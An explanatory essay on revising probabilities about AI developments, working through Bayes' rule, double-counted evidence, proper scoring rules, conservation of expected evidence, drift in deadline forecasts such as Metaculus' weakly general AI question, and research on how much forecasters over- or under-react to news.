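# Revising forecasts about AI as evidence arrives, and recording the reasons

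## What does it mean to revise a probability when evidence arrives?

AI forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities on claims about what AI systems, and the companies and governments around them, will have done by a stated date. Forecasters return to the same question many times. When a new model comes out, a bill stalls, or a study produces a surprising result, they decide whether to change their probability and by how much. The mathematics for this, whose central rule is a single multiplication, goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published posthumously in 1763.

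The Manifold prediction market *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* let traders bet play money on whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would estimate during 2026 that some model has a time horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs on its own.

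Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on most of about 170 tasks, ran each model roughly eight times per task, and fitted a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. At that ratio, an 80% horizon of three hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 12 to 18 hours. This complicates the bet because in May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

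The Manifold question has a deadline, the end of 2026, and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether it ends as yes or no. Both affect what probability a forecaster should give. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, has listed a probability of 85% that the US will have passed legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. The title alone doesn't make clear whether a state law would count, or a clause that binds only federal agencies. Two people who expect exactly the same events could therefore give probabilities of 85% and 40% because they interpret the title differently.

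Manifold's price for a yes on the three-hour question rose from 79%, when trading volume was about 15,000 units of play money, to 86%, when volume had reached 19,000. Bayes' rule connects the prior, which is the probability before taking some piece of evidence into account (here 79%), to the posterior, which is the probability afterwards (here 86%).

### Bayes' rule on an invented bill

The following numbers are invented. A state legislature is considering a bill that would make AI developers publish safety reports, and the question is whether it passes by 31 December. Of fifty comparable bills in earlier sessions, ten passed. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the bill has good reason to start from this base rate, with a prior of 20%. It helps to restate the prior as odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

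By the end of March the committee's chair may announce a date for a vote. The forecaster judges that such an announcement has probability 0.6 if the bill is going to pass and 0.2 if it is not. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, in this case 3. Bayes' rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the announcement comes, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.75, and odds of 0.75 correspond to a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

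Anyone who distrusts the formula can count instead. Imagine a hundred such bills:

| | Vote announced by end of March | No announcement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Bill fails | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

If the chair announces a vote, the bill must be one of the 28 in the first column, of which 12 pass, or 43%. If March ends without an announcement, the bill is among the other 72, of which 8 pass, or about 11%. The rule gives the same result. Silence has probability 0.4 if the bill will pass and 0.8 if it won't, so its likelihood ratio is one half, and the odds drop to 0.125. It is easy to forget to revise the forecast after silence, because newspapers don't report that a vote wasn't scheduled. The average of the 43% and the 11%, weighted by how often each case occurs, must equal the original 20%, and it does.

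The probability that the bill passes, given the announcement, is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the announcement. The probability that it fails, given the announcement, has the same divisor. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the divisor and leaves the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

The two probabilities affect the forecast only through their ratio. If the announcement had been a rare event, with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, it would have moved the forecast exactly as far. A dramatic event that is equally probable either way should not move it at all. The change in percentage points also depends on the starting forecast. A likelihood ratio of 3 moves a forecast of 1% to about 3%, 50% to 75%, and 90% to about 96%.

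Evidence does have a fixed size on a logarithmic scale, where the multiplication becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In base-2 log odds, adding one unit doubles the odds. The bill starts at −2. The announcement raises it by 1.58 to −0.42, while silence instead lowers it by 1 to −3. The move on Manifold from 79% to 86% is an increase of about 0.7, which is what one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would produce. We can't tell from the price what that evidence was, or whether there was any, since traders can also change their minds about old facts.

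Adding log odds makes it easier to see how a sound belief survives some contrary evidence. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, on Read the Sequences, takes the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 95% of the time and points out that even if this is true, one toss in twenty will look like evidence against it. Compared with the hypothesis that the coin is fair, every head adds 0.93 to the log odds (base 2) and every tail subtracts 3.32, so a single tail cancels more than three heads. After nineteen heads and one tail, the total is still about +14, which means the odds have grown by a factor of nearly 20,000. The right response to the tail was to subtract 3.32 and keep tossing, and it would have been a mistake to explain the tail away or drop the hypothesis.

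### Two reports from one source

When adding up evidence, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose that instead of an official announcement, the forecaster reads a newspaper report that the bill has the votes, with the same two probabilities as before, 0.6 and 0.2. A second newspaper then reports the same thing. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each report gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%.

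That would be correct if the two reports were independent once one fixes whether the bill will pass, as they might roughly be if each reporter had canvassed different legislators. If both papers reprinted one wire story, it is wrong. The likelihood ratio for the second report has to take the first as given:

probability of the second report, given the first and that the bill passes ÷ probability of the second report, given the first and that the bill fails

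When the second paper copies whatever the first one prints, both of these probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 43%. Most real cases lie between copying and independent reporting. Suppose the second paper made one phone call of its own, and would run the story with probability 0.9 if the bill is going to pass and 0.6 if it is not. Then the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast rises to 53%. A forecaster who treated five copies of one wire story as five independent reports would go from 20% to 98%.

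AI news reports often repeat the same evidence. On 20 November 2026, METR published new capability results by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. MIT Technology Review covered them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) then summarised that coverage, citing two articles that were both digests of the same MIT Technology Review piece. A forecaster who reads all five has seen one set of measurements five times. The coverage also includes one separate item that deserves its own likelihood ratio, a post in which OpenAI reported that its models do less well on real work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

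Measurements can also share a source, though this is harder to spot. Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI systems, so a test suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's estimated horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in their horizon estimates were highly correlated for this reason, and they were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon. Ten models with long measured horizons are therefore much weaker evidence that horizons are long than ten independent measurements would be. Comparing one model with the next is safer, because an error that raises both horizons by a similar factor largely cancels.

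### Scoring the result

After the deadline, the forecast can be given a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 43% scores 0.57² = 0.32 if the bill passes and 0.43² = 0.18 if it fails. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Some studies add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2, so readers need to know which version a study used before comparing scores.

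The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, as with the Brier score, a 43% forecast for a bill that passes scores 1.22 in base 2. The choice between the two scores matters most for extreme forecasts. If one person gave an event 1%, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened, their Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their logarithmic penalties would be 6.6 and 10.0, and a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty.

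Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability she really holds. For the Brier score this is a matter of algebra. If she believes p and states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 43% but says 70% to sound decisive, her expected penalty rises by about 0.07. Not every natural-looking rule has this property. If she is scored on the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring, her expected penalty is 0.49 if she honestly says 43% and only 0.43 if she says 0%, so the rule rewards her for claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

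Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Among all the claims to which someone gave 70%, about 70% should come true. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, and a forecaster can achieve it without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the earlier example of a hundred bills, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.16. A colleague who says 43% for the 28 bills with an announced vote and 11% for the other 72 is also perfectly calibrated, but averages 0.14. Using the announcement improves the score by only 0.02, a smaller gain than its likelihood ratio of 3 might suggest.

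### What the rule leaves to the forecaster

Bayes' rule takes a prior, a list of hypotheses and a set of likelihoods, and returns a posterior. It supplies none of the three.

The prior depends on which bills the forecaster judged comparable when she counted fifty of them. A colleague who counts only bills sponsored by the majority party might find that 40% of them passed. He sees the same announcement, accepts the same likelihood ratio of 3, and arrives at 67% where she arrived at 43%. Both have applied the rule correctly. Further evidence will bring their percentages together. After five independent items of that strength, including the announcement, she is at 98.4% and he is at 99.4%. But his odds will remain about 2.7 times hers, as they were at the start, as long as they agree on every likelihood ratio.

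The probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is false depends on which alternatives the forecaster considers. Suppose that 64 of the 80 failing bills never had real support, and their chairs announce a vote with probability 0.1. The other 16 have support but die later, in the other chamber or on the governor's desk, and get an announcement with probability 0.6, just like the bills that pass. Together these give 16 announcements in 80 bills, which is where the 0.2 came from. A forecaster who didn't consider that bills with support can still fail would have used 0.1, found a likelihood ratio of 6, and gone to 60%.

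The measure used to resolve a forecast question about AI may also change before the deadline, a possibility that is easy to overlook. One trader on the three-hour question wrote that the best bet was "n/a" rather than yes or no, because METR might not keep reporting the figure. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has ten brackets, from under three months to over seven, which cover every rate at which horizons could grow. Under its rules, if METR releases a new task suite, the question follows that suite if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty at the same task length. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Whether the extended suite is a clear successor of comparable difficulty is a matter of judgement, which a probability for the growth rate doesn't settle.

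The forecaster also needs the likelihoods. For committee votes, she could look through old sessions and count how often an announcement preceded a failure. For the release of a model unlike any before it, there are no past cases to count, so she has to estimate both probabilities, and she may already favour one answer. Small differences in these estimates matter. If she had put the chance of an announcement for a failing bill at 0.3 instead of 0.2, she would have ended at 33% instead of 43%. She must also allow for evidence that is itself mistaken, such as a false report or a flawed study, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1.

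## Can a forecaster know in advance which way a forecast will move?

A forecaster can often tell in advance which way a forecast will probably move. The forecaster following the invented bill can say before March that her 20% will probably go down, because she expects silence from the committee's chair in 72 cases out of 100. But it would be inconsistent for her to believe that her forecast will go down on average. The less likely but larger rise has to balance the likely small fall, and if she foresees an imbalance, she has a reason to change her number today.

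Forecasters call this rule conservation of expected evidence. It follows from addition. A bill that passes does so either after an announcement or after silence, so

P(passes) = P(announcement) × P(passes, given announcement) + P(silence) × P(passes, given silence)

The left side is today's forecast, and the right side is the average of the two forecasts she might hold in April, weighted by her probability of holding each. For the bill, this gives 0.28 × 12/28 + 0.72 × 8/72 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. The same holds over any number of steps. Monday's forecast is the average of Tuesday's possible forecasts, each of those is the average of Wednesday's, and so on until the question resolves.

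The weights are the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who disagrees with her may well expect her forecast to move in a particular direction when she doesn't. Her colleague, who started at 40%, gives an announcement a probability of 0.36, so he expects her April forecast to average 0.36 × 43% + 0.64 × 11%, or about 22.5%. That would be a rise of about 2.5 points, while she expects no change on average, and neither of them is breaking the rule.

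### Worry that one can see coming

When a new AI model impresses people, some of them become more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who can foresee becoming more worried should be more worried now, instead of waiting for the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 8% and the chance that the next model will be startlingly capable at 70%. She says she would probably raise her forecast to 30% if it were, and lower it to 5% if the model disappointed her. Her current forecast should then be 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%. To be consistent with a current forecast of 8%, her forecast after a startlingly capable model could be at most 8%/0.7, or about 11%, even if a disappointing model would lower it to zero.

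The arithmetic shows that her numbers conflict, but not which one to change. She will know more once she has seen the model, which is a reason to raise the 8%. But a vivid demonstration can frighten people even when it shows only what they already expected, and if she knows she reacts this way, she should distrust the 30% instead.

The same reasoning limits the chance a forecaster can give to a large increase. Someone whose forecast is 1% can't think it more than 50% likely to be 2% next year, because the average of next year's possible forecasts would then exceed 1% even if all the others were zero. More generally, the chance that a probability will grow k-fold is at most 1/k. So a pessimist who is 99% sure of catastrophe, and gives survival a 1% chance, should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that to 10%.

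A forecaster can predict the direction of a revision without making a mistake, though some people think otherwise, because the rule fixes only the average change. If she is 90% sure of an election result and will read it in tomorrow's paper, she has a 90% chance of raising her forecast by 10 points and a 10% chance of lowering it by 90. More generally, anyone who leans towards an answer should usually expect further evidence to favour it, so forecasts above 50% tend to creep up and forecasts below 50% tend to creep down, with an occasional large reversal. A forecaster who is doing everything right can therefore make a long run of small changes in one direction.

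A forecaster should sometimes expect her forecast to move towards an outcome she thinks unlikely. Suppose she gives 75% to a company releasing a certain powerful model next year, 12% to a serious accident if it does, and 0% to an accident if it doesn't. Her forecast for the accident is 9%. She is 75% confident that the company will confirm the release and her forecast will rise, and she expects it to fall again later if the model turns out to be safe. Her estimates also imply that the rise will be 3 points, to 12%. If she moves to 40% after learning only that the model was released, either the 12% was wrong or she is overreacting.

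This distinction matters for some recent forecast revisions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought forward their forecasts for an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A blog post of the same month, *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many such revisions looked like repairs to an earlier failure to update, and asked what people had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. That is the right question, because forecasters who had expected roughly these findings should have moved months earlier. Lifland and colleagues wrote that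 the acceleration was very unexpected, and if so, it justified a large revision.

A forecaster who realizes that last year's 1% was careless should replace it at once, however improbable it made the new number. Holding back to look consistent would be a mistake, because conservation of expected evidence describes how she should respond to news, given probabilities she has thought through.

A record of errors that all run in one direction is also harder to interpret than it seems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had made the same mistake, and one of his explanations was that nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the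 faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends.

Suppose someone gives the two trends equal odds, and each quarter's results are twice as likely under the fast trend as under the other. Over four quarters, her probability for the fast trend rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. In hindsight it looks as if she updated too slowly, but at the start she could not have known that her probability would rise rather than fall. Because every question about AI progress depended on the same trend, all of her forecasts would have erred together, so twenty such errors would not be twenty independent signs of bias. Todd also reports a mistake he could have corrected beforehand, which was underrating how a steady trend on a logarithmic scale turns into large jumps in benchmark scores.

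### A test for too much movement or too little

Conservation of expected evidence also determines how much a forecast should move in total. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero when the forecaster is certain. They proved that for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

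To prove this, let p be today's forecast and q tomorrow's. Because the average of q is p, the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²). The p and the average of q cancel, leaving the average of q² minus p², so the expected fall in uncertainty equals the average of (q − p)².

In the bill example, an announcement would move the forecast by 0.229 and silence would move it by 0.089. Squaring these changes and weighting them by their probabilities, 0.28 and 0.72, gives an expected movement of 0.0203. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. An announcement would raise it to 0.245, because 43% is closer to 50% than 20% is, and silence would lower it to 0.099. The weighted average is 0.1397, so uncertainty falls by 0.0203 on average, which equals the expected movement. The average Brier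 score improves by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.14, because p(1 − p) is the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects.

No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so the expected movement over the whole life of the forecast is p(1 − p), or 0.16 for the bill, whatever news arrives. Augenblick and Rabin check this using the claim that two fair coins will both land heads. The forecast begins at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 100% or zero, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

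To test a real set of forecasts, one adds up the movement over many questions and divides by the total fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.2 among forecasters of geopolitical events, which means 20% more movement than there should have been. The ratio exceeds 1 when people neglect their priors or overreact to news, because their forecasts then tend to move away from 50% and have to come back. A ratio below 1 suggests that people cling to their priors or react too little. Augenblick and Rabin advise against running the test until total movement reaches at least 3, which would take about 19 questions like the bill.

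Movement in a forecast on a single question can almost never show that the forecaster is irrational. In an example from the same paper, Abigail's probability that the Republicans will win the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, 78% and 44%. Her movement is 0.21, and she ends slightly less certain than she began. That is too little movement to show she is irrational, even though it looks erratic. A rational forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25, so its movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, and on this argument it is hard to call anything below 5 irrational. Augenblick and Rabin prove tighter limits and suspect from simulations that the true limit is near 1.31, which would still take 33 swings of 20 points each to exceed. There is no equivalent limit for too little movement, because no single series of small movements is improbable enough to reject.

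The test also misses some faults. A forecaster who always went from 50% to 75% would pass, even though the direction of her revisions would be predictable. A forecaster would also pass if she ignored all news about bills like this one, kept every forecast at 20% until the deadline, and then recorded the outcome. She would move by 0.8 in a fifth of the cases and by 0.2 in the rest, and the average of the squares is exactly 0.16. The test works only for probabilities, not for forecasts of a quantity, such as a date or next year's inflation. For those, Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of stated averages could come from a rational forecaster. To judge whether she had moved too much, one would need to know how uncertain she was at each point.

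### How deadlines make forecasts drift

Many AI forecasts give the probability that something will happen by a given date, and this probability should usually fall a little each day that passes without the event. The reason is easiest to see when the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet.

Take an invented question, with a probability of 20%, on whether a particular AI company will suffer a serious security breach within a year. If the hazard rate never changes, the chance in any one month is about 1.8%. As long as nothing happens, the forecast runs like this:

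| Months without a breach | Probability of a breach in the rest of the year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 3 | 15.4% |
| 6 | 10.6% |
| 9 | 5.4% |
| 12 | 0% |

The six-month figure comes from splitting the year into two halves of equal risk. The chance of getting through the whole year is 0.8, so the chance of getting through each half is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.894. The chance of not getting through a half is therefore about 10.6%.

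The forecaster knows at the outset that she will probably revise her forecast downward throughout the year, but the expected change is still zero. In the first month, there is a 1.8% chance that her forecast jumps to 100% and a 98.2% chance that it slips to 18.5%, so on average it stays at 20%. If she anticipated the downward revisions by forecasting 0% immediately, her expected Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.20.

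Movement also balances, but only over all the cases together. In four years out of five, the forecaster's probability falls to zero in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost nothing. In the fifth there is a breach, and the squared jump adds about 0.8 on average. Anyone who looked only at the quiet years would conclude that she underreacts.

Forecasts of when something will happen also drift. At this hazard rate, the median arrival date, by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, is 3.1 years away. If there is no breach by tomorrow, the median will still be 3.1 years away, so the date moves a day later with each day that passes without a breach. Conservation of expected evidence allows this because it applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians. The average arrival date, 4.5 years away, also moves a day later when nothing happens, but the small chance of a breach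 today, which would bring it forward by 4.5 years, offsets that delay in expectation.

How fast the median recedes depends on the shape of the distribution. If the forecaster is certain the event will happen within ten years and thinks it equally likely on any day, the median recedes by only half a day per day. If she instead lowers her estimate of the hazard rate as time passes without the event, the median recedes by more than a day per day.

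### The case of "weakly general AI"

The longest-watched date of this kind is on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which roughly asks when a single system will pass a fixed set of tests. The median once stood at January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020, according to The Decoder. Another reading, taken when the question had 1,581 forecasters, was 14 October 2026. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. More recent readings show a long slide and then a reversal:

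| Date of reading | Median arrival date | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Between the first reading and the third, which were 11 months apart, the median moved 16 months later. A constant hazard rate would account for 11 of those 16 months. The other five might mean that forecasters had become more sceptical about AI after bad news about progress.

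Even those five are doubtful, because the hazard rate implied by the forecasts wasn't constant. In August 2025 the middle half of the distribution ran from January 2026 to June 2030, which is much more spread out than a constant rate would give. With straight lines drawn between the quartiles, about 36% of the probability lay on dates that had passed without an arrival by late July 2026. Once that 36% is removed, the median of the rest is around July 2029. On this rough calculation, the passing of time alone should have moved the median more than two years later. It moved 16 months, so whatever else forecasters learned must, on balance, have made them expect weakly general AI sooner, unless many of them hadn't revisited their forecasts.

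Old forecasts may well explain part of the apparent reversal. In the October reading from Metaculus, the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may believe that a qualifying system already exists but the platform has not yet recognised it. Others may not have updated their forecasts. Discarding the probability on past dates moves the October median from September 2027 to about November 2028 and removes most of the apparent reversal.

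I would still not put the reversal down to neglected forecasts, since a harder question on the same site moved the same way.

Between June and October 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The lower quartile in October was March 2028, still well in the future.

### Should a forecast change every week?

If a forecast's total expected movement is fixed, the size of each change determines how many changes to expect. Thomas Kwa calculates this number in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, where doom means that humanity doesn't survive advanced AI. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Total expected movement is 0.25 and each step contributes 0.01² = 0.0001, so reaching 0% or 100% takes 2,500 steps on average. If the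 evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week.

Kwa didn't think real forecasts would change so often, because some evidence arrives in large pieces. He claimed that in practice an ideal market price for doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

The number 2,500 depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten-point steps, the average is 25. The starting point also matters. A commenter, Lawrence, calculated that a forecast starting at 1% takes an average of 99 one-point steps, but half the time it drops to zero in a single step, and a few very long walks raise the average. He also described a forecaster who gives doom a 50% chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and who will get no warning before it happens. Her forecast falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week. It changes by more than one point only in the week doom arrives, if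 it does, so the expected number of such weeks is 0.5. Another commenter objected that conservation of expected evidence puts almost no limit on the sizes of the changes, so the random walk and the one-point step were both arbitrary choices.

Kwa answered that his practical claim doesn't need a pure random walk. The S&P 500 share index often moves by 1% in a week, though in rare weeks it moves by 10%. The movement total supports him. One-point changes in half the weeks of a decade would add up to 260 × 0.0001 = 0.026, about a tenth of the 0.25 expected for a forecast of 50%. A few large shocks could account for the rest. So the disagreement is over whether informative news about AI risk arrives in most weeks or hardly ever, which algebra can't settle. In a joint statement, Kwa and Lawrence agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't, and that the no-warning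 model almost never fits a sufficiently smart forecaster. Kwa thought that AI allows many reasonable small changes, while Lawrence was unsure whether most people should be in that position.

The total is also useful for someone who suspects that they change their mind too much. One reader noticed that their probability of doom often moved by 5 points within one to three weeks. A forecast that starts at 50% has an expected total of 100 such moves, or ten a year over a decade, while a move every two weeks would be 26 a year. The reader concluded that they were updating too much, though by Augenblick and Rabin's limits a single record like this wouldn't prove it. Part of the excess may be mood, though Kwa and Lawrence thought people mostly leave mood out of the numbers they report. They advised against trying to change a forecast every week, and recommended thinking about the question itself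 instead of about each news article.

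## Do accurate forecasters revise often, and by how much?

Kwa and Lawrence disagreed about how often an ideal forecaster would revise. Psychologists have studied how far real people revise, and for decades their results seemed to conflict. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes two research traditions. In 1968 Ward Edwards called people conservative because new evidence moved their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough. In the early 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people who judge a case by its recent, memorable or distinctive features, giving base rates too little weight and the latest news too much.

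Both mistakes fit into a formula that attaches a weight to each part of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets a and b to 1. For Edwards's conservative people, b is below 1, and for people who neglect base rates, a is below 1. In the earlier example of the invented bill, the base rate is 20%, the announcement's likelihood ratio is 3, and the correct posterior is 43%. If b is one half, the forecaster stops at 30%. If she ignores the base rate, so that a is zero, she goes to 75%. If both weights are one half, she says 46%, which is nearly right although she has made both mistakes. So a single answer can't show which mistake a person tends to make. An experimenter has to vary the prior and the evidence separately, or take one of them out of the problem.

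### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) started participants at a prior of 50% and varied only the evidence. The log odds of that prior are zero, so the base rate doesn't affect the correct answer. In their simplest experiment, they showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. The task is like guessing which of two bags a chip came from. If 60% of the chips in the first bag are red and 40% in the second, a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a participant's probability for the first bag from 50% to 60%.

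When the correct answer was two-thirds or higher, participants fell short of it. When it was below 60%, they overshot, and they treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. In the March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues summarise the results with a curve on which perceived strength is 0.88 times the true strength raised to the power 0.76. If strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve gives these answers:

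| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

Earlier researchers found mostly conservatism because they tested mostly strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues checked a survey of more than 500 treatment blocks from 21 papers and found none in which participants saw a signal that should have left them less than 60% confident.

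Their explanation is that people know which way to move but are unsure how far, so they treat every signal as closer to middling strength than it is. Some of their results fit this explanation. Participants who did badly on a test of reflective reasoning overreacted more to weak signals and underreacted more to strong ones, and practice reduced both errors. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

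Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. Nobody knows the true strength of a piece of market news, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in. Today's news is usually a much stronger signal of the S&P 500's level tomorrow than of its level in three months. Using over 5 million bets on more than 20,000 sporting events and over 4 million option prices, they compared how far the implied probabilities moved with how much uncertainty the movement removed. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved about the right amount or too little. Prices are an imperfect guide to beliefs because they also reflect attitudes to risk. But the paper, published in 2025, also includes a more naturalistic experiment, which showed the same pattern.

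Many weak items can have a large combined effect. Suppose the forecaster following the bill reads ten independent news items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of passage. Together they should take her from 20% to 39%. If the fitted curve also holds away from 50%, she will treat each item as having a ratio of 1.16 and arrive at 52%. This assumes that she revises after each one. Participants who received several signals at once gave too little weight to how many there were, so if she saved the ten items and considered them together, she might come closer to 39%, or she might revise too little.

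How much people revise also depends on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when revising a forecast of the next outcome.

The earlier example of a fast and a slow trend in AI progress, with equal odds, shows how the two tasks differ. Suppose a quarter's results are strong with probability two-thirds on the fast trend and one-third on the slow one. One strong quarter should raise the probability of the fast trend from 50% to 67%, as before, but it should raise the probability of a strong next quarter only from 50% to 56%, because luck affects each quarter's results. Someone who behaved like Fan and colleagues' participants would put the probability of the fast trend below 67% and that of a strong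 next quarter above 56%.

People also don't always overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue that a signal's strength depends on several features of the situation, and that people adjust only partly for the features they attend to. Insensitivity to one feature produces the usual pattern, they say, but insensitivity to several can make people overreact to both weak and strong signals. A forecaster therefore can't tell from these experiments whether she should make her own revisions larger or smaller.

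### Four years of geopolitical forecasts

In the laboratory, experimenters know the correct answer because they filled the bags. For a real event, nobody knows what the right probability was on a given day, so researchers have to compare forecasters over many questions to see which habits go with better scores.

Atanasov and colleagues studied this using data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Their main sample was 515 volunteers who worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts, and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were mostly about world politics and stayed open for a median of 81 days.

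The researchers measured how often forecasters updated, how far they moved, and how often they confirmed their previous number. In their example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by a certain date. She later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45%, and finally drops to 9%. Her frequency is 3, counting the initial forecast and the two changes. Her magnitude is 28 points, the average of the 20-point and 36-point changes. Her confirmation rate is 25%, because one of her four entries repeated the previous number.

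The average participant made 2.0 forecasts per question, an initial forecast and one change. The average change was 20 points, and 19% of entries were confirmations.

A question that takes a surprising turn can produce both a large revision and a bad score, which would make large revisions look worse than they are. To avoid this, Atanasov and colleagues split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated the procedure fifty times. They then divided people at the median frequency, 1.6 forecasts per question, and at the median magnitude, 19 points:

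| Changes | Brier score (0 to 2) | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

On this doubled scale, answering 50% every time scores 0.5. Discrimination measures how well a person's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that don't, and higher is better. Each score equals 0.583 plus the calibration error minus the discrimination, where 0.583 depends only on the questions. The best and worst groups' scores differ by 0.140, of which discrimination accounts for 0.119. The people who made small, frequent changes were better calibrated, but most of their advantage came from being better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

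Atanasov and colleagues' model predicts a score of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits. It predicts an improved score of 0.33 for an otherwise similar forecaster who makes 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7, and the same score for one whose average change is 10 points instead of 20. These are differences between people, so they don't show what would happen if one person changed her habits.

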